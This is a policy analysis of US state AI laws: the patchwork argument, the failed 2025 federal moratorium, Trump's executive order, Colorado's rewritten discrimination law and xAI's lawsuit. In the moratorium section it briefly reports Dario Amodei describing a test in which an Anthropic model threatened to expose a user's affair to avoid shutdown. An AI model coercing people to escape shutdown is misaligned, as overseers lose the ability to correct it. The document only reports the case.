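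Other counts of binding laws are lower, in the dozens. Hayden's own review of 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025 found 33 with rules specific to developers or deployers, in 12 states. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 laws in 14 states over the same three years. MultiState's 26 laws come from 13 states in 2025 alone, so the three counts must use different tests for what binds a company.

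California accounts for eight of the 26 laws on MultiState's list, twice as many as Texas, which comes second. People who worry that California sets the rules for everyone therefore have a better case than Winters and Weiland suggest in their fact check. They found that 62% of the AI laws signed in 2025 came from states that Trump won, and that California ranked only 12th. But they counted laws of every kind, and their data ended on August 11, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53.

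### Volume, variation and contradiction

The patchwork argument depends more on how much state requirements differ on the same subject than on how many bills states have proposed. Some of its supporters go further and allege that state laws contradict each other, so that a company cannot obey one without breaking another. The number of bills is weak evidence of either problem, because a hundred identical bills would raise the count by a hundred without adding any variation.

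Legislators do copy each other. Pham and colleagues compared bill texts and found several that closely followed model bills, one associated with the software company Workday and another written by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Frazier and Thierer themselves mention a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states that was trying to write a uniform AI discrimination law. Each state that introduced the group's bill would have added to the count of proposed AI laws, even though the group was trying to reduce variation between states.

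The chatbot laws do vary. States considered more than 100 chatbot bills in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14, by Brennen's count. Most of the new laws build on 2025 laws from California and New York, with warnings that the chatbot is not human and rules on self-harm and sexual content. But they differ on age verification and parental supervision. Engine, a group that advocates for startups, notes in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that Oregon lets individuals sue and that Georgia's law covers chatbots built into other products. Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) also describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape".

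Two states can share a concern and still require different notices, on different screens, for different users. Hayden argues that state laws show an emerging consensus because they return to the same concerns, such as safety and transparency, but this underestimates the problem for companies, which have to follow particular rules. Ball objects in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* that legislators now use "transparency" for many unrelated mandates. Some bills would require employers to tell staff or customers about their use of AI, while a New York bill would put duties on news outlets.

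#### What variation costs

Compliance costs can add up even if no two laws conflict. If following one state's chatbot law cost a company $100,000, and 80% of the work carried over to each additional state, complying in 12 states would cost $320,000. If nothing carried over, it would cost $1.2 million. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that the overlap between laws can matter as much as their number. Startups complain more than large companies because large companies can spread a fixed cost over more customers.

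Cost estimates would be more useful, but the main critics don't offer them. Engine says a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, but doesn't estimate their cost. Lee's *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws* argues that differing audit and disclosure rules multiply costs, also without a dollar figure. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* makes a similar argument based on six states, but only Colorado had enacted the law it describes. Virginia's governor had vetoed that state's bill, and the Texas bill later lost most of its private-sector mandates.

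Bills that fail can still burden companies somewhat, because companies don't know which ones will pass. Connecticut enacted a narrower AI law in 2026 after two failed attempts, and New York's Senate passed a broad discrimination bill that year even as Colorado retreated. A company that ignored such bills could be unprepared if one passed. But it can safely ignore a bill that creates a task force, so only a small part of the thousand creates this uncertainty.

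#### Looking for a contradiction

Adler asked critics to name the contradictions they had in mind. Lee comes closest to doing so, but the rules in Lee's two examples differ without contradicting each other. The first compares an Illinois bill that would require companies to disclose their use of AI with a Maine law that requires disclosure only when a reasonable consumer might be misled. A company that always discloses would satisfy both. The second contrasts a North Carolina bill on rent-setting algorithms with Florida's lack of any such rule. A company that followed North Carolina's rule everywhere would break no law in Florida.

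Texas's and Colorado's AI laws could conceivably have conflicted over discrimination. Texas bans intentional discrimination with AI, but does not treat unequal results alone as proof of intent. Colorado's original law also covered unlawful unequal results. A company that evened out results by treating applicants differently by race might have complied with Colorado's law but risked breaking Texas's. It could have avoided the problem by choosing another fix, and Colorado replaced its law before any company had to comply with both.

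The best candidate for a contradiction is between a 2026 Tennessee chatbot law and a Washington one. According to Engine, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. Washington requires companion chatbots to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. If a supportive response to a suicidal user counts as emotional support, a company could have trouble training one chatbot for both states. A response that only refers the user to a crisis line might satisfy both laws, and a company could also stop offering companion chatbots. Engine lobbies against laws like Tennessee's and may be reading this one broadly, so a court might find no conflict.

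Even without a strict contradiction, Tennessee's law is hard to confine to Tennessee, because a company can show different notices to users in different states but usually trains one model for the whole country. Frazier and Thierer made the same objection to SB 1047, which they said would have let California dictate AI development nationwide. Perault and Ramaswamy add that such laws leave developers few ways to reduce the cost. One law in one large state is enough to cause this problem, so it doesn't depend on the number of bills.

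The frontier laws do not contradict each other on their main points. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. So far only Illinois requires audits, so state laws have not yet forced labs to find different auditors in different states to evaluate them on different metrics, as Frazier and Thierer predicted they would.

### What would remain without the consumer bills

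Even without consumer bills, people could still cite hundreds of state AI bills. Removing the 340 bills in the University of Florida's four consumer themes would leave more than 600, including the 223 on government. The true remainder is probably smaller, because some of the unsorted bills are probably consumer bills too.

The effect on actual mandates would be much larger. Without the consumer laws, only SB 53 and RAISE would remain of the 28 laws from 2025 that bind private companies, and adding the similar Illinois law would still leave little variation among them. Consumer bills therefore account for most of the mandates behind the patchwork argument and a good part of the bill count. Without them, an opponent of frontier laws who relied only on the thousand bills would lose most of the case.

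But opponents of frontier laws can make their case without consumer bills, as they showed when they warned early on that SB 1047 would contribute to a patchwork of state laws. According to Hayden, the Trump administration has cited RAISE alongside Colorado's law as an example of what is wrong with state regulation. In December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, again called for a consistent national approach. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, mentions the Illinois audits and California's chatbot laws in the same sentence. Frontier laws are also easy to find without a long list of bills. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker*, which covers laws that apply across industries, includes SB 53 and RAISE on a short list with Colorado's SB 24-205.

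Some critics would object to the frontier laws even if every state adopted the same one. Lee wants Congress to prevent states from setting de facto national standards. Engine, which says inconsistency is the central problem for startups, also worries that the frontier laws are too similar. It argues that a template designed for the largest developers will affect the startups that build on their models. OpenAI, by contrast, endorsed the Illinois bill and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that everyone else follows.

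## The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws of every kind

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove this moratorium. In November, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. After that failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11. The moratorium would have blocked consumer and frontier laws together, so its defeat is useful evidence on whether consumer laws expose frontier laws to preemption or protect them from it.

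### The moratorium in the budget bill

The moratorium covered state and local laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025). Colorado's discrimination law regulated automated decision systems, such as software that scores job applicants. SB 53 and RAISE, both still bills at the time, regulated models. The moratorium covered both kinds of law, so a state could not have kept one by giving up the other.

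The main exemption was for generally applicable laws. States could also have kept laws that made AI easier to adopt, for example by simplifying permits. The House version also exempted criminal laws, but the Senate version did not, according to a report by the Center for American Progress. The think tank warned that the Senate version might have stopped Utah from enforcing a new law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

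The proposals would have blocked state AI laws of every kind without replacing them, which Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks was unprecedented. By contrast, when Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" but left alone their laws on airport zoning and damaged luggage.

The Senate can pass a budget reconciliation bill with a simple majority, but the bill's provisions must affect the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to broadband grants. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he first proposed to bar states that regulated AI from a $42 billion fund, then only from a new $500 million one.

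If states stood to lose only the smaller fund, California could have turned down its share and kept its laws. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in a committee press release that states would have no such choice, because the Commerce Secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until it accepted the new money. The Center for American Progress also thought the conditions probably reached the whole fund. This uncertainty makes it hard to say how many laws the moratorium would have stopped.

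The provision's fate came to depend on Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She wanted to protect state laws on child sexual abuse material and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars unauthorized copies of musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to list child safety and artists' likenesses among the exempt subjects. But a law on those subjects would be exempt only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

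That condition probably defeated the purpose of the deal. Arnold and Bullock explained the same evening in *The AI Moratorium* (2025) that a comma's placement suggested the condition applied to every subject on the list. The ELVIS Act would probably fail the condition because AI companies bear nearly all of that law's burden.

Blackburn abandoned the deal within two days. She said the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that until Congress had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, it should not block state ones. She then joined Democrats on an amendment to strike the moratorium, according to Andrews, who covered the vote for the privacy association IAPP. Only Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium.

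### What "generally applicable" means

Experts agree that a "generally applicable" law does not single out AI, but they agree on very little else about the phrase. Bullock's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) puts SB 53 outside the exemption because that law imposes duties specifically on AI companies. Colorado's discrimination law would have been outside the exemption for the same reason.

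The ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It covers copying by any technology, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made voices easy to copy. A court could look at the text and exempt the law, or look at its purpose and block it. Old laws that happen to burden AI more than other technologies raise a similar problem. Cantwell cited state robocall laws, some of them decades old, which treat automatic dialing systems differently from human callers. Bullock found no court decisions that would settle such cases and expects judges to disagree.

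The Blackburn deal made the phrase even harder to interpret. The R Street Institute, which supported the deal, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that it only added examples to an exemption that already covered civil rights law, product recalls and much else. Arnold and Bullock thought the deal narrowed the exemption, because general laws had previously been exempt no matter how much they burdened AI. Their reading fits the text better, because the new condition would have had no purpose if it did not limit anything.

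Even under a generous reading, more consumer protection than frontier oversight would have survived. A job applicant who suspected a hiring program of discrimination would have lost any AI-specific right to notice, but could still have sued under a state civil rights law. General liability law might likewise let people sue a frontier developer after a disaster, but it does not require the developer to publish a safety framework or report a near miss, as frontier laws are meant to do.

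### Who opposed the moratorium, and why

Most opponents talked about present harms. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a coalition of more than 130 groups working on children's safety, consumer protection and responsible innovation objected that states would have to prove their laws were not too burdensome. The ACLU warned about discrimination in housing, credit and jobs. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the exemptions "meaningless", and EPIC (2025), a privacy group, doubted they would save the ELVIS Act.

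State officials of both parties objected as well. In May, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress to defend laws on explicit deepfakes, rent-setting software and spam calls. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium because it would take away states' power to protect their residents.

Cantwell's list of endangered laws shows which examples opponents expected to persuade senators. Colorado's discrimination law was only one of dozens of entries. She also listed election deepfake laws in Montana and Arizona, privacy rights in 17 states, and robocall laws in Arkansas, Louisiana, North Carolina and Oklahoma, four states with two Republican senators each. She even listed three chatbot bills that had not passed. She did not mention SB 53 or RAISE, although New York's legislature had passed RAISE that month.

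Some opponents did raise the risks of advanced AI. In a New York Times op-ed in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Because he expected AI to change so much in that time, he thought Congress should not block state laws without a national policy in place. As an example of the risks, he described a test in which an Anthropic model threatened to expose a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, and said such a standard could then supersede state laws.

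Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign on AI safety, also worked against the moratorium. At least one Republican, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, shared their concern. She had voted for the budget bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and said she would have voted no had she known, because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

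The alliance was therefore real, but it is less clear that its members were protecting each other. The Blackburn deal offered children's and artists' groups an exemption of their own, and many turned it down. They said the exemption would not work, which was reason enough to refuse it even if they cared nothing for frontier laws. Their refusal is therefore not strong evidence of solidarity.

The 99–1 vote also makes senators look more opposed to preemption than they were. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to strike it. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes its defeat to vague drafting and its awkward fit with budget rules. That explanation is only partly convincing, since the drafting mattered because Blackburn valued particular state laws and was unsure they would survive.

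### The November defense bill

House leaders returned to the idea in mid-November. The National Defense Authorization Act passes every year, so legislators often attach unrelated measures to it. On November 18 Trump called for a single federal standard, either in the defense bill or in a separate one. He complained that some states were trying to put DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) ideology into AI models, and said a federal standard could protect children.

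Bullock noted on November 24 that Republicans had not released their proposal, so its wording and exemptions were unknown. Thirty-six attorneys general still wrote to oppose it. In early December, House leaders gave up on adding it to the defense bill, which passed without preemption.

Getting enough votes was harder than in the summer because, outside the budget process, the Senate needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which meant winning over seven Democrats. Bullock concluded that a future moratorium would have to include some federal AI policy to have a realistic chance. He recommended what amounts to one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces a state duty only if it imposes a federal duty of the same kind. For example, a federal transparency rule for frontier developers could displace SB 53's transparency section, but not a state law on self-driving cars.

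Bullock's proposal is much more careful than the moratorium, but the first state laws it would preempt are those on frontier AI. He considers frontier development largely a matter of interstate commerce that Congress would ideally regulate. A bill of this kind would leave Colorado's discrimination law in place unless Congress also wrote rules on algorithmic discrimination.

### The December executive order

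An executive order cannot void state laws, so Trump's order directed federal agencies to sue states, threaten their funding and look for preemption powers in existing law. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), committed the government to a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". It told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy.

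The order also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that made AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that might force companies to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. States with laws on the list would lose access to broadband money not needed for building networks.

The order's exemptions for child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI applied only to the preemption bill that the White House was to recommend to Congress. The task force could still sue over a child safety law. Frontier laws were not exempt from any part of the order.

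### Which laws the proponents had in mind

In public, the proponents mostly attacked discrimination laws. Shortly before the July vote, Cruz told the Senate that left-wing groups wanted to use blue-state rules to mandate "woke AI". The executive order names only one state law, Colorado's, and says it might force models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, making a similar complaint about altering "truthful output to comply with DEI".

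The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the order but wanted a federal framework to distinguish "protections, such as child safety and transparency" from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". That approach would apparently have left in place much of what frontier laws do, since SB 53 is mainly a transparency law.

But the White House objected to frontier laws too. In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and blamed it for much of the states' interest in regulating AI. A draft of the order that leaked in November criticized SB 53 as a burdensome law based on speculation about catastrophic risk, and cited the thousand-bill figure. The signed version dropped the criticism and the figure, but its concern with compelled disclosure also applies readily to frontier laws, which consist largely of duties to publish and report.

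Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, were more explicit and named RAISE and Colorado's law as targets in a letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

The Commerce Department's list, due on March 11, 2026, should have shown how the administration ranked these laws, but the department had not released it by late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). If the list had included Colorado's law but no frontier law, it would have been good evidence that the administration's real objection was to consumer laws. Without the list, the best evidence is the change between the draft and the signed order, which suggests that the White House disliked both kinds of law but thought Colorado's made a better public example.

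### What came of the order

Agencies missed most of the order's early deadlines. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found that three of the main tasks were still unfinished more than a month after they were due.

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Established January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | March 11 | Not public by late April |
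| Broadband funding conditions | March 11 | Unfinished in late April |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on preemption | March 11 | Proposed July 1; still a proposal in late November |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not fall due without the list |
| White House recommendation for a preemption bill | None | Four-page framework, March 20 |

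The delay at Commerce mattered most for frontier laws because the FCC's deadline to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard depended on Commerce publishing the list. That standard would preempt conflicting state ones, and it could have conflicted directly with SB 53 and RAISE.

The agencies that did act concentrated on Colorado. On April 24 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's discrimination law. The department's announcement did not mention the new task force, so the order may not have prompted the move, though Jenner & Block thinks it could have.

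The FTC's theory also concerns discrimination laws. As Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains, the commission would consider a company deceptive if it distorted its model's outputs toward an undisclosed goal. If a state law required such distortion, the company could not obey both that law and the federal ban on deception, so the federal ban would preempt the state law. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's law as its example, even though the governor had signed a lighter replacement seven weeks earlier.

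The theory has an obvious gap, because a company could avoid the deception by disclosing what it had done. EPIC objected more broadly that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory would also do little to preempt SB 53, which does not require developers to change their models' outputs.

By late November 2026, neither the lawsuit nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Justice Department had also created a second AI task force, this one to coordinate its civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

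The order may still have discouraged some legislators, as Brennen suspects because fewer states enacted AI laws. A threat can deter legislators even if it would fail in court. Axios reported that White House officials also called legislators in Republican states to seek changes to bills the officials disliked. Yet ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found in June that other states were still pursuing AI laws. Illinois enacted its frontier law in July.

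In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general went beyond defending their own states' laws and asked Congress for a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development*, 2026). Their daily work is consumer protection, but they were now asking for rules on how companies build AI. The reason may have been the preemption fight or events in AI that year.

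### Did consumer laws provoke preemption or prevent it?

There is a good case that state consumer AI laws both helped and hindered the governance of advanced AI risk, with different laws having each effect. Proponents of preemption complained about laws against algorithmic discrimination, while the senator who brought down the moratorium wanted to protect children and musicians. Cruz and Trump had an ideological argument against Colorado's law that they could not easily have made against the ELVIS Act or a ban on explicit deepfakes.

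The push for preemption would probably have existed without Colorado's law. Large AI companies and their trade associations asked the White House for preemption in early 2025, and industry groups had made the patchwork argument against SB 1047 before Colorado's governor signed the law. Colorado's discrimination law gave conservative voters a reason to care, because opponents could call it "woke", a charge that is difficult to make against a law about reporting stolen model weights.

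Colorado's law may also have drawn attention away from frontier laws. The Justice Department's lawsuit and the FTC's theory both took up time officials could have spent on California's or New York's laws. But frontier laws may just have been harder to attack, because they have no rule about unequal outcomes for such a lawsuit to challenge.

The argument that popular consumer laws shielded frontier laws is stronger for the moratorium than for anything later. Few voters had heard of RAISE or SB 53 in June 2025, and Cantwell did not mention them. If Cruz had proposed to block only laws on frontier models, Blackburn's stated objections would not have applied, and most of the 130 groups would have had less at stake. Amodei and the AI safety groups would still have opposed him, perhaps with the governors, who cared about state authority in general. That coalition would have been much smaller, though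 it might still have won. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the Senate vote.

The protection lasted only as long as preemption bills covered every kind of state AI law. Proponents learned from the defeat, and by December the White House was promising not to ask Congress to preempt child safety laws. The main House bill of 2026 would let states regulate deployers and protect minors, but would block new duties on developers in the areas that frontier laws cover.

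## Colorado's discrimination law, rewritten before it took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in May 2024, but no company ever had to comply with it. It is the only state law named in President Trump's December 2025 executive order, and xAI and the Justice Department later asked a federal court to strike it down. Legislators then replaced it, two years after the signing, with the narrower SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. If a troubled consumer law can damage frontier AI laws, the damage should be easiest to find in this case.

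### Two years of second thoughts

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 less than a month after its introduction, and Polis signed it with "reservations". He warned about a patchwork of state laws and objected that the bill regulated results, while discrimination laws usually target intent. Within weeks, in June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. All three now raised the patchwork concern, saying they wanted to encourage a national framework and did not mean to create "one of 50 distinct regulatory frameworks". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes these officials' statements in its case against the state.

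In May 2025, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three Colorado Democrats in Congress asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027. At a special session that August, legislators considered replacing most of it with light transparency rules, but agreed only to postpone the law to June 30, 2026. Polis convened a working group in October. On March 17, 2026, the group published a draft that removed the requirement to reduce the risk of discrimination.

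xAI's lawsuit can't have given legislators the idea for the rewrite, because the working group had proposed dropping the central duty about three weeks before xAI sued. The suit may have hurried them, since they had not yet introduced a bill when xAI filed it and passed one within five weeks. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the new law followed months of legal and political pressure, including the lawsuit. The executive order came before the working group's draft, so federal pressure may have contributed, though Polis had held the same objections since 2024.

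### What the replacement dropped and kept

The main loss in the rewrite was the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Another law firm's summary, Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, describes a change from a broad governance framework to requirements for transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

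| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | Duty removed |
| Internal governance | Risk-management policies and impact assessments | Recordkeeping |
| AI's part in the decision | Any use of its output as a basis for the decision | More than trivial, and it affected the outcome |
| What developers tell deployers | Discrimination risks and how the developer reduced them, among other things | Intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data |
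| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The narrower test for AI's part in a decision could exclude many ordinary uses. xAI gave the example of a judge who uses AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants, with their law schools and grades. xAI argued that the spreadsheet would count as a basis for the hiring decision under the old law, even if the software added no bias. The spreadsheet probably would not meet the new test, because it would not have changed who got the job. The new law also covers only technology that processes personal data to produce an output such as a ranking or a score, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

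Colorado's general civil rights law still applies to hiring and housing. Legislators removed a duty to prevent harm in advance, but they also made it harder to shift liability for discrimination. According to Holland & Knight, SB 26-189 voids contract clauses that would protect a party from paying for its own discriminatory acts involving these tools. A software vendor, for example, could not make an employer cover the cost of the vendor's own discrimination.

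Weiser's department was still writing the detailed rules in late October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and any obligation to follow them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which the Chamber considered too vague to plan around. The Chamber acknowledged some constructive changes by the department, but business objections continued even after the central duty was gone.

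The same rules will implement HB 26-1263, a chatbot safety law that Colorado also enacted in 2026. The legislature was evidently still willing to regulate AI after two years of trouble over SB 24-205. This is evidence against the political-capital argument, at least for consumer laws in Colorado. It is weaker evidence about whether the legislature would have passed a frontier bill.

### The lawsuit and the federal intervention

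xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, seeking to block SB 24-205 before it took effect. It made six constitutional claims. Two concerned free speech, two concerned interstate commerce, and the others were that the law was too vague and that it denied people equal protection.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The law firm Proskauer thinks this was the first time since the executive order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) objected on equal protection grounds that Colorado was forbidding unintentional differences between groups while permitting some deliberate ones, because the law exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

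The department also argued that the law would push companies to deliberately balance their systems' results across groups. As quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it said that companies would have to monitor results for different groups and would adjust their systems to avoid liability when differences appeared, even if no court had found those differences unlawful. The statute covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so a difference that existing law allowed would not have violated it. But a cautious company might have evened out lawful differences anyway.

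The court let the department join the case on the day it asked. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal government has an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The department could use the same right to join a challenge to a frontier law such as SB 53 only if the challenger made an equal protection claim. It could also sue California directly, but it would need another legal basis.

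#### The state's response

Colorado has not defended the law in court. Weiser did not oppose the federal intervention, and he agreed with the plaintiffs to suspend the case. In August 2025 he had called the law "really problematic", and xAI cited the remark as evidence of the burden the law imposed. But after the executive order, he promised to sue if the administration withheld federal money from Colorado because of the law.

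On April 27 a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to enforce SB 24-205, or any replacement enacted that session, until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's rules, and can amend its complaint to address the new law. The order bars enforcement for any violation up to 14 days after the court's ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket showed neither an injunction request nor an answer from the state by mid-November.

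If Weiser adopted the rules on December 15, for example, xAI would have until January 12 to file. The court would then need time to decide, and Weiser could not later pursue violations from before the 14-day period ended. The order's wording does not limit this protection to xAI. In Colorado, the legal duty may begin well before anyone can enforce it, although IAPP describes the start of 2027 as the beginning of the "compliance era" for these technologies.

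The order was an agreed pause and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. So far the case has produced no precedent that would help or hurt SB 53.

#### What remains of xAI's case

SB 26-189 removes the duty behind xAI's main complaint, which was that Colorado would force it to change its Grok models' answers. The act's exemption for general-purpose chatbots may also cover part of xAI's business, because the company's consumer terms already forbid using Grok for decisions about things like jobs or loans. Its business terms do not forbid this, and xAI told the court that it was gaining customers who would use Grok for decisions on lending, insurance and housing. xAI could avoid the new law by giving up that market, but it probably does not want to.

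The rewrite made Colorado's law a less attractive political target, but it may have made xAI's lawsuit more relevant to frontier AI laws. If xAI continues the suit, its objections to disclosure and to the law's reach outside Colorado would probably matter more than before. A ruling on those points would be more relevant to California's SB 53 than a ruling on the original discrimination duty would have been.

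### Would the claims work against SB 53?

The equal protection claim would not apply to SB 53, which does not require developers to compare outcomes by race or sex and contains no exemption for diversity programs. The Justice Department's entire argument against Colorado depended on such features.

xAI's broadest speech claim would also be weak against SB 53, though it could threaten a stricter law. xAI argued that choosing training data, fine-tuning a model and writing its standing instructions are editorial decisions, much like designing a video game. Colorado's duty would have interfered with those decisions, for instance by leading a developer to add the sentence "she worked as an engineer" to its training data to balance one about a man. The complaint also alleged that users would lose access to Grok's unaltered answers.

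SB 53 requires developers to write and follow their own frontier AI frameworks, but it does not prescribe any particular answer or training method. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been more exposed to a free-speech challenge, because it would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. xAI considers even a filter that refuses requests for bomb-making instructions a value judgment by the developer. If a court accepted that every such safeguard is protected expression, a state would have to meet a demanding constitutional standard to require one.

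#### Compelled disclosure

xAI's claim about disclosure is the most serious for SB 53. Colorado's original law would have required developers to publish how they managed discrimination risks and to report likely discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. xAI argued that these requirements forced it to speak, so courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling goal and is using the least restrictive means of reaching it.

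Under *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, courts are more lenient toward some required disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information, such as calorie counts on menus. xAI argued that this leniency applies only to commercial speech, particularly misleading advertising. It also argued that a developer cannot describe its discrimination risks without taking sides in a moral dispute and making subjective judgments.

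Parts of this argument apply well to California's SB 53. A frontier AI framework isn't an advertisement, and an assessment of catastrophic risk depends on predictions about which experts disagree. xAI relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court covering California sided with X against a state law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech. That ruling binds federal trial judges in California but not those in Colorado, so this part of xAI's argument could be stronger in a case against SB 53.

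California would have good answers, however. Whether someone stole a model's weights is much closer to a plain fact than whether a hiring tool is fair. SB 53 also requires developers to send incident reports to a state office, so those reports are less like public statements. xAI suggested that Colorado could test models for bias itself instead of making companies write reports. Testing would be a poor substitute for SB 53's reports, because testing a public chatbot cannot reveal a theft or an accident inside the developer's systems.

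xAI also argued that Colorado had little need for the disclosures because developers and academics already publish studies of bias. An opponent of SB 53 could make the same argument about the safety policies that leading labs publish voluntarily. But voluntary publication also suggests that the burden is small, and a company can stop publishing when it has bad news.

xAI did not need Colorado's law to develop these arguments. It had already sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI attacked that law as compelled speech and as a forced disclosure of trade secrets. The article appeared in January, three months before the Colorado suit. Even if Colorado had never regulated algorithmic discrimination, California would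 have had to prepare for a free-speech challenge to its disclosure rules.

#### Interstate commerce and vagueness

xAI also objected that Colorado was regulating events in other states. The law protected any Colorado resident, wherever that person happened to be. If a Coloradan visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used Grok for a medical decision, xAI said, Colorado's law could apply even though nothing had happened in Colorado. The Supreme Court has left room for challenges to laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. xAI's difficulty is that it has many registered users in Colorado.

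This claim is less promising against California. In the complaint, xAI lists itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as companies headquartered in the state, so much of what SB 53 regulates is located there. New York and Illinois are in a weaker position because their frontier laws apply to developers based in California. Those states would have to rely on the companies offering their models to local users.

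xAI's other commerce claim used the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, which weighs a law's burdens against its local benefits. xAI said that complying could require retraining Grok for the whole country, and that the law's benefits were speculative and existing civil rights laws already provided them. SB 53 doesn't require retraining, and no federal statute imposes similar reporting duties. An opponent could still call SB 53's benefits speculative, since it addresses disasters that have not happened. But a developer large enough to need a safety framework can write and follow one at modest cost, unless the framework promises expensive safeguards.

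xAI asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes in Colorado's law, and how many complaints amount to a "credible report" of discrimination. The vagueness claim would be harder to make against SB 53, which defines many of its central terms with numbers. Some of its other phrases, such as "meaningful human oversight", leave more room for dispute, but a developer can usually tell in advance whether SB 53 covers it.

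### Colorado as a warning

Federal officials have used SB 24-205 as their example of state overreach, even after its repeal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July 2026, two months after Polis signed the replacement, that a federal proposal specifically mentioned the old law. Softening a consumer law may therefore do little in the short term to ease political pressure on the state itself or on states with frontier laws.

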